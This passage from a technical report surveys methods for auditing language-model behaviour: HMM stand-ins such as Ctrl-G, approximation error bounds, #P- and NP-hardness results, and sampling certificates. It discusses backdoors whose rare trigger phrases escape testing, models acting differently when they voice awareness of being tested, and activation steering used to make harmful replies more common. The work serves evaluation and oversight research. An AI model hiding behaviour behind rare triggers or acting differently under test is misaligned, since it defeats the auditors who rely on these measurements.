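The usual stand-in is a hidden Markov model (HMM), which produces text one token at a time while moving between h hidden states. At each step it draws a new hidden state z, with probabilities that depend only on the previous state, and then a token x, with probabilities that depend only on the new state:

P(x₁ … xₙ, z₁ … zₙ) = P(z₁) · P(x₁ ∣ z₁) · ∏ₜ P(zₜ ∣ zₜ₋₁) · P(xₜ ∣ zₜ), with t running from 2 to n

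In a hidden Markov model (HMM), the text so far affects the rest only through the current hidden state, so a program can store one number per state instead of one per possible text. An HMM is a smooth and decomposable circuit, so marginals and conditionals are easy to compute. Many sequences of hidden states can produce the same text, so the circuit is not deterministic and the most likely text may be hard to find.

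Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, built a system called Ctrl-G on this idea. They sampled 5 million texts from TULU2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and fitted an HMM with 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters. Ctrl-G uses the same HMM for every later query. Building such an HMM takes little compute. For a model of similar size, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, drew 2 million samples in about 2 GPU hours and fitted the HMM in at most 3 more.

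All 5 million texts were responses to the same instruction to continue a given text. The HMM therefore imitates TULU2 only on that task, and an auditor interested in a different mix of prompts has to sample again.

### Ctrl-G

Ctrl-G takes its queries as *deterministic finite automata*. Such an automaton has a finite set of states, including one start state and some accept states. It reads a text token by token, and a fixed rule determines the next state from the current state and token. It accepts the text if it ends in an accept state.

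Suppose an auditor counts a reply as a refusal if it contains the phrase "cannot help", and each word is one token. Three states are enough:

- In state A, the phrase has not begun. The token "cannot" leads to B, and any other token leads back to A.
- In state B, the last token was "cannot". The token "help" leads to C, another "cannot" leads back to B, and anything else leads to A.
- State C is the accept state, and every token leads back to it.

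Tokens that lead from one state to the same next state share an edge, so this automaton has six edges.

The query is the probability that the finished text, n tokens long, will satisfy the constraint α, given the tokens so far. Let W(t, z, s) be the probability of ending in an accept state when, after t tokens, the HMM is in state z and the automaton is in state s. At the end of the text, W is 1 for accept states and 0 for the others. The program then works backwards:

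W(t, z, s) = Σ P(z′ ∣ z) · P(a token that leads from s to s′ ∣ z′) · W(t + 1, z′, s′)

The sum runs over all hidden states z′ and all automaton states s′ that an edge connects to s. The program handles each combination of position, edge and pair of hidden states once. This gives the theorem of Zhang and colleagues that the computation takes O(n·m·h²) time for n future tokens, m edges and h hidden states, meaning that the time grows at most in proportion to n·m·h². To answer the query, the program averages W over the hidden states that the HMM could be in after the text so far. For the refusal automaton, with 200 tokens and 32,768 hidden states, the computation takes about 1.3 trillion steps, or roughly a second on a data-centre GPU.

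An auditor could read off this probability and stop there. Zhang and colleagues used it to steer the language model instead. By Bayes' rule, the right distribution for the next token, given that the finished text must satisfy α, is

P(next token ∣ text so far, α) ∝ P(next token ∣ text so far) · P(α ∣ text so far, next token)

The language model supplies the first factor. The second is intractable for the language model, so Ctrl-G takes it from the HMM, a substitution that Van den Broeck calls "abusing Bayes rule". In his example, the text so far is "It's a pain" and the text must not be toxic. The language model gives "in" a probability of 0.3 and "to" a probability of 0.1. The HMM gives a non-toxic text a probability of 0.1 after "in" and 0.8 after "to". The products are 0.03 and 0.08, so "to" becomes the more likely choice.

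In the 2024 experiments, human raters judged story passages that had to contain given phrases, have a given length, or both. Ctrl-G met the constraints every time. GPT-4, a much larger model, met them in 57% of the tasks that continued a story and 36% of those that filled a gap in one. Raters scored the writing in GPT-4's continuations higher, at 4.40 out of 5 compared with 4.08 for Ctrl-G, but preferred Ctrl-G's writing when filling gaps, at 3.67 compared with 3.44.

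The perfect score is no evidence that the HMM's probabilities were accurate. Even with a badly fitted HMM, if a token makes the constraint impossible to satisfy, W is zero in every hidden state and Ctrl-G never chooses that token. The quality ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, since a badly fitted HMM would tend to make the language model write awkward text. However, the experiment did not compare any of the HMM's probabilities with the language model's own.

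### Richer constraints and semantic attributes

Some simple constraints need very large deterministic automata. To check whether the 20th token from the end is a keyword, the automaton must track which of the last 20 tokens were keywords, which takes about 2²⁰ states. A *nondeterministic* automaton can have several next states for the same token, and accepts a text if any path through it ends in an accept state. It needs only about 20 states here, but a text can have several accepting paths, and counting each accepted text only once is #P-complete.

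Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs*, estimate the probability by random sampling instead, in polynomial time and with a guaranteed bound on the relative error. Their system satisfied all 500 test constraints, while Ctrl-G finished fewer than half within the 256-second time limit. Where they could compute the HMM's exact probabilities, the largest error was about 0.3%, and the guarantee allowed up to 10%. They note that the guarantee applies to the HMM's probabilities and does not bound the error between the HMM and the language model. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) extends the method to automata with a stack, a form of memory that can track nested brackets.

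Auditors ask what a text means more often than whether it contains a particular phrase. *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) handles attributes such as toxicity with a simple classifier that gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights to score how likely the text is to be non-toxic. Because the score is a product over tokens, the same backward pass can compute its exact expected value over all the HMM's continuations. Fitting a classifier for a new attribute takes about ten seconds.

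Weng and colleagues drew 25 continuations for each prompt from GPT-2 Large. Steering reduced the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 25.4% to 1.6%, and generation took only about 10% longer. The method is less convincing as a way to measure toxicity. Its classifier must penalise "kill" equally in a threat and in advice about a frozen computer program, and the team found that neural classifiers matched the reference toxicity scores clearly better. An expected toxicity computed this way therefore approximates both the language model and the meaning of "toxic".

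### How far off can the answer be?

Suppose the probabilities that the language model and the stand-in give to any event differ by at most ε. The smallest such ε is the *total variation distance* between their distributions. The stand-in's marginals are then off by at most ε. Leland and Choi prove the same bound for the probability of the most likely case, though the case itself may differ. This second bound is of little use for long texts, because even the most likely reply usually has a probability far below ε.

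Conditionals are worse. For events A and B,

p(A ∣ B) − q(A ∣ B) = [p(A, B) − q(A, B)] ÷ p(B) + q(A ∣ B) · [q(B) − p(B)] ÷ p(B)

Each square bracket is at most ε in size, and q(A ∣ B) is at most 1, so the error is at most 2ε ÷ p(B). This bound can be halved. Let a be p − q on "B with A", b be p − q on "B without A", and r = q(A ∣ B). The right-hand side then equals [(1 − r) · a − r · b] ÷ p(B). Neither a nor b exceeds ε in size, so the error is at most ε ÷ p(B). The argument also works with p and q swapped, so the auditor can instead divide by q(B), which the stand-in provides.

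The table uses an optimistic value, ε = 0.01. The middle row uses 2.3%, the share of interactions in which Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed awareness of a test.

| Condition B | P(B) | Simple limit, 2ε ÷ P(B) | Sharp limit, ε ÷ P(B) | ε needed for an error of at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of all conversations | 0.5 | 4 points | 2 points | 0.025 |
| Model voices awareness | 0.023 | 87 points | 43 points | 0.00115 |
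| One conversation in a thousand | 0.001 | none | none | 0.00005 |

The sharp limit is attainable. Suppose a model voices awareness in 2.3% of conversations and refuses in exactly half of those. If a stand-in moves a probability of 0.01 from "aware and complies" to "aware and refuses", its probability for every event is still within ε = 0.01 of the model's, but its refusal rate in aware conversations is 93% instead of 50%. Leland and Choi use a similar construction to prove that a small total variation distance does not guarantee accurate conditionals.

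They also show that the relative error of a marginal can be arbitrarily large. With ε = 0.01, the stand-in's estimate of the rate of a one-in-a-million leak might be nearly 1%.

### Can the auditor find out ε?

These limits are useful only if ε is known, and ε is difficult to measure. According to *Total Variation Distance Estimation through Domain Reduction* (2026), total variation distance is hard to compute even between distributions whose variables are all independent, and this hardness carries over to probabilistic circuits. The paper gives a fast approximation for mixtures of distributions with independent variables, but a language model is not such a mixture.

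The auditor can also bound ε indirectly, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL). Both models give the exact probability of any full text, so the auditor can estimate the divergence by sampling texts from the language model and averaging log(p ÷ q), where p is the language model's probability for the text and q is the circuit's. Pinsker's inequality then gives ε ≤ √(KL ÷ 2). This guarantees ε ≤ 0.01 only if the divergence over the whole text is at most 0.0002 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

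HMMs are nowhere near that. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) improved on a plain HMM, lowering perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 10–15%. On text sampled from a language model, no other model can have a lower expected perplexity than the language model itself. The plain HMM must therefore have been at least 0.1 nats per token away from the language model, or about 3 nats over the 32 tokens of each sample. Pinsker's limit is then above 1 and rules nothing out. The true distance could be much smaller than this limit, but the auditor has no certificate that it is.

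The same work identifies one source of the error. Changing "coach" to "employee" in "they fired the <x> after just one" barely affected the plain HMM's predictions for the next word, although "season" and "game" should be much more likely after "coach". Earlier text can affect an HMM's predictions only through the hidden state, which carries at most 15 bits of information when there are 32,768 = 2¹⁵ states. A random six-digit code carries about 20 bits, so an HMM of this size can repeat such a code from its prompt at most 3.3% of the time, while a language model copies it easily. Auditing the HMM in place of the language model would therefore not show whether the language model leaks codes from its prompt.

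Yidou-Weng and colleagues still use the HMM to model future tokens, but a neural network sets the initial hidden-state probabilities from the language model's representation of the prompt. This cut next-token perplexity by 60%. The new stand-in is still limited to 15 bits, though it can use them better.

### Would a bigger or better circuit help?

More hidden states raise the information limit, and other circuits are more flexible than HMMs. Leland and Choi prove that no fast method can produce a close stand-in for every distribution, unless P equals NP. Their theorem covers every type of model with tractable marginals, circuits included, and any ε below 1/4. The proof turns a good stand-in into a solver for SAT:

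1. Take a logical formula f over the variables X₁ … Xₙ and add a variable Y. Build a new formula that is true in two situations: when Y and f are both true, or when Y is false and every X is true.
2. Let P be the uniform distribution over the assignments that make the new formula true. If f has no solution, only one assignment remains and Y is false in it, so P(Y) = 0. If f has a solution, P(Y) is at least 1/2.
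3. A stand-in within ε < 1/4 gives Y a probability below 1/4 in the first situation and above 1/4 in the second. Computing that one marginal therefore decides whether f has a solution.

The theorem is stated for total variation distance. It extends to a family of other measures, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Pearson's χ² and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, because a small enough value of any of these guarantees a small total variation distance. Requiring a small relative error on every marginal doesn't avoid the problem either, since that is an even stronger requirement.

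A second theorem needs no assumption about P and NP. For certain distributions over n × n grids of bits, a decomposable circuit of size about n² is enough. A circuit that is also deterministic needs a size of at least 2^(cn), for some constant c > 0, even to come within a total variation distance of just under 1/16. Finding the most likely case requires determinism, so an auditor who wants that as well as marginals may need an exponentially larger circuit, even if a rough imitation would do.

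Both theorems concern worst cases, so a trained language model might be much easier to imitate than the distributions in the proofs. But the theorems rule out a general procedure for turning any model into a small circuit with a guaranteed ε. The auditor would have to establish ε for each model separately, and there is no known practical way to do this.

### Guiding a search without certifying the answer

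An auditor most needs a stand-in for rare events, because a few thousand samples from the language model itself give a good estimate for common ones. But a stand-in seems to be least useful there, because ε is much larger than the probability it computes. The researchers who build these systems mostly use them to generate text, where errors in the stand-in do less harm.

Dang and colleagues let the HMM propose tokens for several partial texts in parallel, then reweight and resample the texts according to the language model's own probabilities. As the number of parallel texts grows, the results converge to the language model's true conditional distribution even if the HMM is a poor imitation, although a poor imitation requires more computing time. In a test of function calling, where a model must request data in a strict format, an HMM with 1,024 states reached 71.5% accuracy with 16 parallel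 texts, and one with 16,384 states reached 71.6%. The smaller HMM made generation about three times slower than without constraints, and the larger one about ten times slower. Convergence is guaranteed only in the limit, so an auditor still does not know how many parallel texts a rare behaviour requires.

The detoxification results also suggest that good steering needs only a rough approximation of the language model. Without steering, the average toxicity score of the worst continuation was 0.385. Steering with a plain HMM lowered it to 0.163. Yidou-Weng and colleagues used a model that predicted the next token far better than the plain HMM, but it lowered the score only slightly further, to 0.152.

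An auditor can use the same method to search for a behaviour, such as leaking a password. The HMM steers the language model towards transcripts that contain the behaviour, and the auditor can compute the exact probability of each one found under the language model. However crude the HMM is, each such transcript proves that the behaviour can occur, and their total probability is a lower bound on its frequency, as with beam search.

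If the search finds nothing, the auditor has learned much less. A behaviour that occurs once in ten million texts will probably not appear among 5 million training samples, and neither will a backdoor that a developer has tied to a secret phrase. With no examples to learn from, the HMM may assign the behaviour almost no probability in the contexts that trigger it, and so direct the search away from those contexts.

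## Can the exact probability of a behaviour be computed for a language model?

If a stand-in isn't accurate enough, the auditor has to query the language model itself. Nearly all large language models are *autoregressive*, which means they compute the probability of each next token from the tokens before it. Some exact answers therefore take very little computation. But most questions about behaviour concern many possible texts at once, and their exact answers are usually infeasible to compute.

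### One continuation and all continuations

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a particular 200-token reply is just the product of 200 next-token probabilities. Suppose the auditor instead wants the probability that the tenth token is "Sorry", whatever the first nine are. The program then has to cover every possible run of nine tokens:

P(x₁₀ = "Sorry" ∣ prompt) = Σ P(x₁ … x₉ ∣ prompt) · P("Sorry" ∣ prompt, x₁ … x₉)

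With GPT-2's vocabulary, this sum has 50,257⁹ terms, or about 2 × 10⁴². A computer that evaluated a trillion terms per second would need more than 10²² years.

Boyd and colleagues work out how many next-token distributions a program must compute to answer each of five common types of query. They break each query into blocks that list the tokens allowed at each position. For example, the query for "Sorry" first appearing as the third token allows anything except "Sorry" in the first two positions and only "Sorry" in the third. V stands for the size of the vocabulary and K for the number of steps.

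| Query | Example | Cost | GPT-2, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | Is the next token "Sorry"? | 1 | 1 |
| Token K steps ahead | Is the tenth token "Sorry"? | V^(K−1) | 2 × 10⁴² |
| First occurrence of a at step K | Does "Sorry" first appear as the tenth token? | (V−1)^(K−1) | 2 × 10⁴² |
| a before b | Does "Sorry" appear before "Sure"? | (V−2)^K | 1 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Exactly n occurrences of a in K steps | Does "Sorry" appear exactly once in ten tokens? | C(K, n) · (V−1)^(K−n) | 2 × 10⁴³ |

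C(K, n) is the number of ways to choose n positions out of K. The "a before b" query has no time limit, so the number of distributions given for it is for computing a lower bound that ignores everything after step K. That number is also a loose upper limit. Every sequence in the query ends in a, so about (V−2)^(K−1) distributions are enough, which brings the number back to around 2 × 10⁴².

A smaller vocabulary helps only to a limited extent. Four of the models that Boyd and colleagues tested had vocabularies of only 29 to 98 symbols, such as the characters in Shakespeare's works or the apps on a phone. Even for these, they computed exact answers only up to four steps ahead and used sampling beyond that.

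### Why the same query is easy for a Markov chain

In a Markov chain, the next token depends only on the current one. As with the hidden states of an HMM, a program can merge all texts that end in the same token. It stores their total probability and updates it at each step:

P(xₖ = v) = Σᵤ P(xₖ₋₁ = u) · P(v ∣ u)

Each step takes V² multiplications, so the whole query takes time of order K · V². For the tenth token with GPT-2's vocabulary, that is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ operations, which a GPU can do in a few seconds at most.

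The program cannot merge texts in this way for a general autoregressive model, because any earlier token may affect what comes next. Fixing the network's size does not help. *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers* (Chen, Gilroy and colleagues, 2017) studies recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and update a fixed set of neurons. In the paper's model, a single neuron can store all the text read so far in the digits of one number, so even a small network can have a different state for every text.

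Ctrl-G could handle any constraint that a small automaton can check, but only because its HMM also had a limited number of states. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) shows that a simple automaton is not enough when the language model is a general autoregressive model. Its example is the requirement that a text end after exactly L tokens, which an automaton can check by counting.

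### A single token can encode a count

A sum with 2 × 10⁴² terms might still have a shortcut. On a smooth and decomposable circuit, one pass adds up 2¹⁰⁰ terms. To show that language models have no such shortcut in general, we can build a model whose marginals count the solutions of a logical formula:

1. Take a formula f over n yes-or-no variables.
2. Let the model write n bits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, whatever came before. Every assignment to the variables then has probability 1/2ⁿ.
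3. Let the model check the bits against f and write 1 as its last token if they satisfy it, or 0 if they don't.

The probability that the last token is 1 equals the number of solutions of f divided by 2ⁿ. For example, the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or not x₂ or x₃)" is true for five of the eight assignments, so the model ends in 1 with probability 0.625.

Every next-token probability in this model is easy to compute, since checking one assignment is quick. But computing the exact probability of the last token would also give the number of solutions of any formula, so the query is #P-hard. Pachet and Roy use almost the same model, except that it stops after the bits if they satisfy the formula and writes one more token if they don't. Even computing the exact probability that a reply has a given length is therefore #P-hard.

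The argument still holds for real language models, which use a softmax, a function that never gives any token a probability of exactly zero. If the model writes the wrong last token with probability below 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, the auditor can recover the count by rounding the answer to the nearest multiple of 1/2ⁿ.

Putting the logic puzzle in the prompt addresses a more serious objection, which is that nobody would build a model around one. An auditor could give an ordinary chatbot a formula and ask it to write n random bits, followed by a verdict on whether they satisfy the formula. If one model followed this instruction reliably for formulas of any length, computing exact marginals would be #P-hard for that model alone, with only the prompt changing between instances. This is an idealisation, because real models have limited context windows and make mistakes. It still suggests that more capable models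 are harder to analyse exactly, because a model that can carry out more kinds of computation can encode more hard problems.

### Approximate answers to the marginal

For the same model, it is hard to approximate the probability of a final 1 to within any guaranteed relative error, because such an estimate would show whether that probability is zero, and so solve SAT.

A small additive error is much easier to achieve, because sampling works however many variables the formula has. Kwisthout, in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, traces this result to Henrion's 1986 work and adds that if the permitted error is below 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, rounding again gives the exact count, so the problem is as hard as exact counting. An auditor can get within one percentage point with little computation, but not within an error that shrinks exponentially with the length of the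 text.

Knowing that a behaviour can occur may not help much with estimating how often it does. Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, studied restricted formulas, such as those in which every clause has only two variables. An algorithm can decide in linear time whether such a formula has a solution, but even approximating the number of solutions is intractable for most of the restricted classes he considered.

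Chakraborty and colleagues argue in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* that counting to within a relative error, with high probability, is the only relaxation of exact counting that provably becomes easier with access to a solver for NP problems. SAT solvers are solvers of this kind and often work well in practice, so the result matters for models that translate into compact formulas. The formula for a language model with billions of weights, however, would be enormous.

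### Conditioning on what the model does later

An auditor can condition on a prompt by putting it in the model's context and running the model. This requires no extra computation, because every probability the model outputs is already conditional on the text in its context. The auditor can condition on a particular chain of thought in the same way, by pasting it in after the prompt.

Conditioning on something the model has yet to do is much harder, and here even additive error doesn't help. A small change to the previous construction proves it:

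1. The model writes a bit x₀ and then n more bits x₁ … xₙ, all random.
2. It then writes "accept" in two situations: if x₀ = 1 and the other bits satisfy f, or if x₀ = 0 and the other bits are all 1. Otherwise it writes "reject".
3. The auditor asks for P(x₀ = 1 ∣ accept).

If f has s solutions, there are s accepted texts with x₀ = 1 and exactly one with x₀ = 0. They are all equally likely, so

P(x₀ = 1 ∣ accept) = s ÷ (s + 1)

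This probability is 0 if f has no solution and at least 1/2 if it has at least one, so an estimate with additive error below 1/4 would be enough to solve SAT. For the formula with five solutions, the probability is 5/6.

Extra random bits widen the gap. Suppose the model writes ten more bits, which can take any value when x₀ = 1 but must all be 1 when x₀ = 0. The answer becomes 1,024 · s ÷ (1,024 · s + 1), which is either 0 or more than 0.999. With enough such bits, the auditor cannot efficiently achieve any fixed error below 1/2, but can always stay within 1/2 by answering "0.5".

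Sampling fails here because the condition can be extremely rare. If f has 100 variables and no solution, the model writes "accept" about once in 2.5 × 10³⁰ texts. The hardness result does not rule out good estimates when the condition is fairly common, as it can be when the condition is that the model says it is being tested.

Dividing one estimate by another doesn't avoid the problem either. If the auditor estimates both P(q, e) and P(e) to within a factor of 1 + ε, their ratio is correct to within a factor of (1 + ε)². Additive errors give no such guarantee when the condition e is rare.

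The condition must be one fixed text that the auditor can write down and that comes before the output in question. "How likely is a refusal, given this exact chain of thought?" meets this requirement. "How likely is a refusal, given that the chain of thought mentions a test?" does not, even though the reasoning comes before the refusal, because the condition covers every chain of thought that mentions a test. Questions asked after an incident usually fail the requirement too. For example, an auditor who asks what kind of reasoning tends to precede a leaked password is conditioning on the leak, which comes after the reasoning.

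### Changing the order of the text

The direction of a question can make an easy problem hard. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers documents that give a large number and then its two prime factors. A program can easily generate such documents by choosing two primes, multiplying them and writing the product first. A language model also has to write the product first, so to continue "The prime factors of m are" correctly, it would have to factor m, a problem with no known efficient algorithm on ordinary computers. If the factors come first, the model only has to multiply, but an auditor who asks which factors came before a given product has to factor it.

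A developer cannot, in general, do the hard computation just once by training a second model to imitate the first under the condition. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) shows that, unless P equals NP, there is an efficient autoregressive model and an easily checked property for which no efficient autoregressive model can produce exactly those texts that the first model can write and that have the property.

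Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, prove a similar result that holds however much data and computation go into training. They consider texts that consist of a formula followed by one of its solutions. Checking such a text is easy, but predicting the first bit of the solution from the formula can require solving SAT. Even if a model's parameters grow polynomially with the length of the text, it cannot approximate some next-token probabilities to within a constant factor. The proof assumes that a polynomial amount of precomputed information would not make NP problems easy, which is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP.

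### The older results on Bayesian networks

Researchers established most of these limits in the 1990s, for *Bayesian networks*. Each variable in such a network has a small table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its "parents", the variables it depends on directly. Lin and colleagues describe a Bayesian network as an autoregressive model of fixed-length strings. If a model writes the variables one at a time, parents first, it can look up each next-token probability in a table. Hardness results for Bayesian networks therefore also apply to any class of language models that can do these look-ups.

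Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating a conditional probability in a Bayesian network is NP-hard for every additive error below 1/2. According to Kwisthout, their proof needs only one observed variable and at most three parents per variable. The problem therefore stays hard even when the condition is short and the local dependencies are simple. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, adds that randomised algorithms don't help unless every NP problem has an efficient randomised algorithm.

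Dagum and Luby also found an exception in 1997. Sampling gives a good relative error in polynomial time if the auditor conditions on only a few variables and the ratio between each value's highest and lowest probability, across all settings of its variable's parents, is never very large. This works for a single token because its marginal is an average of its probabilities after different texts, and a modest number of samples is enough to estimate an average of numbers that are all within, say, a factor of 10 of each other.

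Language models are far from meeting this condition. "York" is a likely token after "New" and a very unlikely one almost everywhere else, so the ratio is enormous. It is even more extreme in the hard constructions above, where the last token is practically certain once the bits are in place. Huggins concludes that determinism is an obstacle to tractable inference. This is a problem for auditors, because a reliable model is nearly deterministic in the same way.

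### The most likely reply, and replies of any length

The single most probable reply is also hard to find. Pachet and Roy prove this with another model that writes n random bits. If the bits satisfy f, the model stops, so the reply has probability 1/2ⁿ. If they don't, the model adds one of two filler tokens at random before stopping, so each of these replies has half that probability. The most probable reply therefore contains a solution whenever one exists. Always picking the most probable next token can miss the most probable reply, because a likely first token may lead only to many unlikely replies.

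Chen and colleagues had already shown that the problem is NP-complete for one-layer recurrent networks if the text's length is at most polynomial in the network's size. They also proved that no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the best probability unless P equals NP.

If there is no limit on the length of the text, some questions about these networks can't be answered by any algorithm. Chen and colleagues built a network that simulates an arbitrary computer program. The network's text ends with probability 1 if the program halts, and with probability below 15% if it runs forever. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program halts, so none can decide in general whether a network of this kind is certain to finish its text. Nor can any algorithm decide in general whether two such networks give every text the same probability. In practice, developers cap the length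 of replies, which makes these questions decidable, though answering them may still take too much computation.

Boyd and colleagues cite this work as evidence that conditional queries are NP-hard. Its theorems do not cover marginals or conditionals, so the "accept" construction and the results on Bayesian networks support that claim better.

### Hidden reasoning and neural judges

When a model writes a chain of thought before it answers, even the probability of one particular answer is a sum over every chain of thought that could lead to it. Lin and colleagues prove that, for some models that produce hidden text before visible text, just deciding whether a given visible text has a probability above zero is NP-complete. Hidden text that comes after the visible text doesn't cause this difficulty.

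The definition of the behaviour can be a second obstacle, and simplifying the language model would not be enough to remove it. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a lack of structure in the distribution (the language model) from a lack of structure in the constraint (the definition of the behaviour). If every token were independent of the others, the probability that a text ends in "love" would take one look-up. But auditors usually rely on a neural network to judge whether a reply is a refusal or toxic. Even if all the tokens were independent and uniformly random, the probability of a "refusal" verdict would be the share of all texts that the judge accepts, and counting the inputs that a ReLU network accepts is #P-complete.

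An auditor who needs an exact probability can sometimes change the question so that the first token of the reply shows the behaviour. If the prompt asks for "A" or "B", a single run of the model gives the exact probability that the reply starts with each. Exact probabilities for the second token would take about 50,000 runs of GPT-2, which is still feasible. However, choosing "B" for "I would refuse" is not the same as refusing, and a model that has to answer at once may behave differently from one that reasons first.

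## How much can sampling and other estimates tell an auditor?

Auditors who can't compute a probability exactly can estimate it by running the model many times and counting how often the behaviour occurs. The number of runs they need depends on how accurate the estimate has to be and how rare the behaviour is, not on the size of the model, though each run of a larger model takes more compute.

### What plain sampling costs

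An auditor draws n prompts independently from an input distribution, runs the model once on each, and finds the behaviour in a share p̂ of the runs. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance that p̂ is far from the true rate p:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

If we set the right-hand side to δ, the risk of error that the auditor accepts, and solve for n, we get n = ln(2/δ) ÷ (2ε²). For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, that is about 18,400 runs. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number. Extra questions require few extra runs, because the auditor can use the same runs for all of them. To be 95% confident about 1,000 behaviours at once, the auditor divides δ by 1,000, which raises n only to about 53,000.

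An error of 0.01 is far too large for a behaviour that occurs once in a million runs. To rule out a failure rate above p with confidence 1 − δ, the auditor needs about ln(1/δ) ÷ p runs without a failure, because the chance of seeing no failure in n runs at rate p is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). At 95% confidence, ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million such runs. Measuring a rate that low to within 10% of its true value takes far more, about 384 million runs, because the auditor must observe about 384 failures.

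The last column of the table applies when the auditor can only use runs that meet some condition, and one run in 1,000 meets it.

| Goal, at 95% confidence | Runs | Runs if one in 1,000 counts |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a rate to within one percentage point | 18,400 | 18.4 million |
| Rule out a rate above one in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 million |
| Rule out a rate above one in a million | 3 million | 3 billion |
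| Measure a rate of one in a million to within 10% | 384 million | 384 billion |

### Statistical certificates and their limits

When some runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson method turns the number of failures into an upper limit on the true failure rate. If the true rate were at that limit, the auditor would see so few failures only 5% of the time. The limit is about 3.0 ÷ n after no failures in n runs, 4.7 ÷ n after one and 17 ÷ n after ten. An auditor who sees ten failures in 10,000 runs can certify, with 95% confidence, that the model fails on at most 17 in 10,000 prompts from the tested distribution. The certificate requires no assumptions about how the model works, but the auditor has to choose the number of runs in advance, because sampling until the result looks good invalidates it.

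The certificate applies only to the distribution that the auditor sampled. If no prompt is more than r times as likely in deployment as in testing, the failure rate in deployment is at most r times the certified limit. This bound helps when what users ask shifts modestly, but it is useless against an attacker, who can send a prompt that the test distribution almost never produces. A model can complete three million test runs without a failure and still have a backdoor that works every time, if the trigger phrase appears in fewer than one test prompt in a million.

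The measured failure rate also reflects errors by the judge, the program or person that decides whether a reply counts as a failure. If the judge misses a share m of the failures and wrongly flags a share f of the harmless replies, then as the number of runs grows, the measured rate approaches p · (1 − m) + (1 − p) · f instead of the true failure rate p. If f is one in 1,000, a model that fails once in a million runs and a model that never fails both appear to fail about once in 1,000 runs.

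*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test's results can depend on the number of runs. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five models trained to refuse them, and had another model judge the replies. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked its most probable token. When it wrote 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

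With so many replies, even a very good judge could produce this pattern by mistake. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one flagged reply even if the model never wrote anything harmful. The Olmo figure is some reassurance, because 82% of requests had no flagged reply. If false alarms were spread evenly, they could affect at most about one in 50,000 replies. But other models write different replies, and the judge may make more mistakes on those.

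### Importance sampling

Plain sampling is expensive for rare behaviours because nearly every run is a zero. *Importance sampling* draws from another distribution q, in which the behaviour is more common, and corrects for the change:

P(behaviour) = Σ p(x) · h(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x) ÷ q(x)] · h(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of the text x under the subject model, and h(x) is 1 if x shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. The auditor samples texts from q and averages h(x) × p(x) ÷ q(x) over them.

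In the best case, sampling from an altered model takes far fewer runs than plain sampling. Suppose a behaviour has a probability of one in 10,000, and the altered model shows it half the time but keeps the relative probabilities of the different harmful replies. Every harmful reply then has a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 samples from the altered model are harmful, and the estimate has a standard error of about 4.5% of the true value. Plain sampling would need 5 million runs to be as precise.

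Real altered models change the relative probabilities, so the weights vary and a few texts can dominate the average. The problem is more serious if the subject model can misbehave in a way that q almost never produces. The estimate is then usually too low, and is right on average only because rare samples would make it far too high. An auditor can't tell from the samples that the estimate is too low.

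For q, Boyd and colleagues used the language model restricted to the tokens that a query allows. The weight of a text is then the product of the total probabilities of the allowed tokens at each position. For example, if the query is for "Sorry" first appearing as the third token, and the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.02 at the first position, 0.03 at the second and 0.01 at the third, the weight is 0.98 · 0.97 · 0.01, or about 0.0095. Every sample contributes a number like this instead of a zero or a one. On GPT-2, this produced the sixfold cut in variance, the same reduction as taking six times as many samples.

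Their beam search keeps, at each step, the smallest set of partial texts whose total probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Its lower bound is close to the true probability if a few texts account for most of it, but is nearly useless for behaviours that can be worded in countless ways. If no single harmful reply has a probability above 10⁻²⁰, finding a million of them gives a lower bound of at most 10⁻¹⁴. A hybrid of search and sampling did better than either alone, but all these methods need a query that lists the allowed tokens at each position, and nobody can define harm that way.

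### Sampling from an unsafe copy of the model

Angell and colleagues get around this by making the subject model itself less safe:

1. They record the model's activations at one layer on safe and unsafe examples and take the difference between the two averages.
2. They add a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model writes, a technique known as activation steering, which makes harmful replies more common.
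3. To keep the weights from varying too much, they mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or hand over to the original model after the first few tokens.
4. They choose the strength of the steering and the other settings on a tenth of the requests, then sample from the result and weight the replies.

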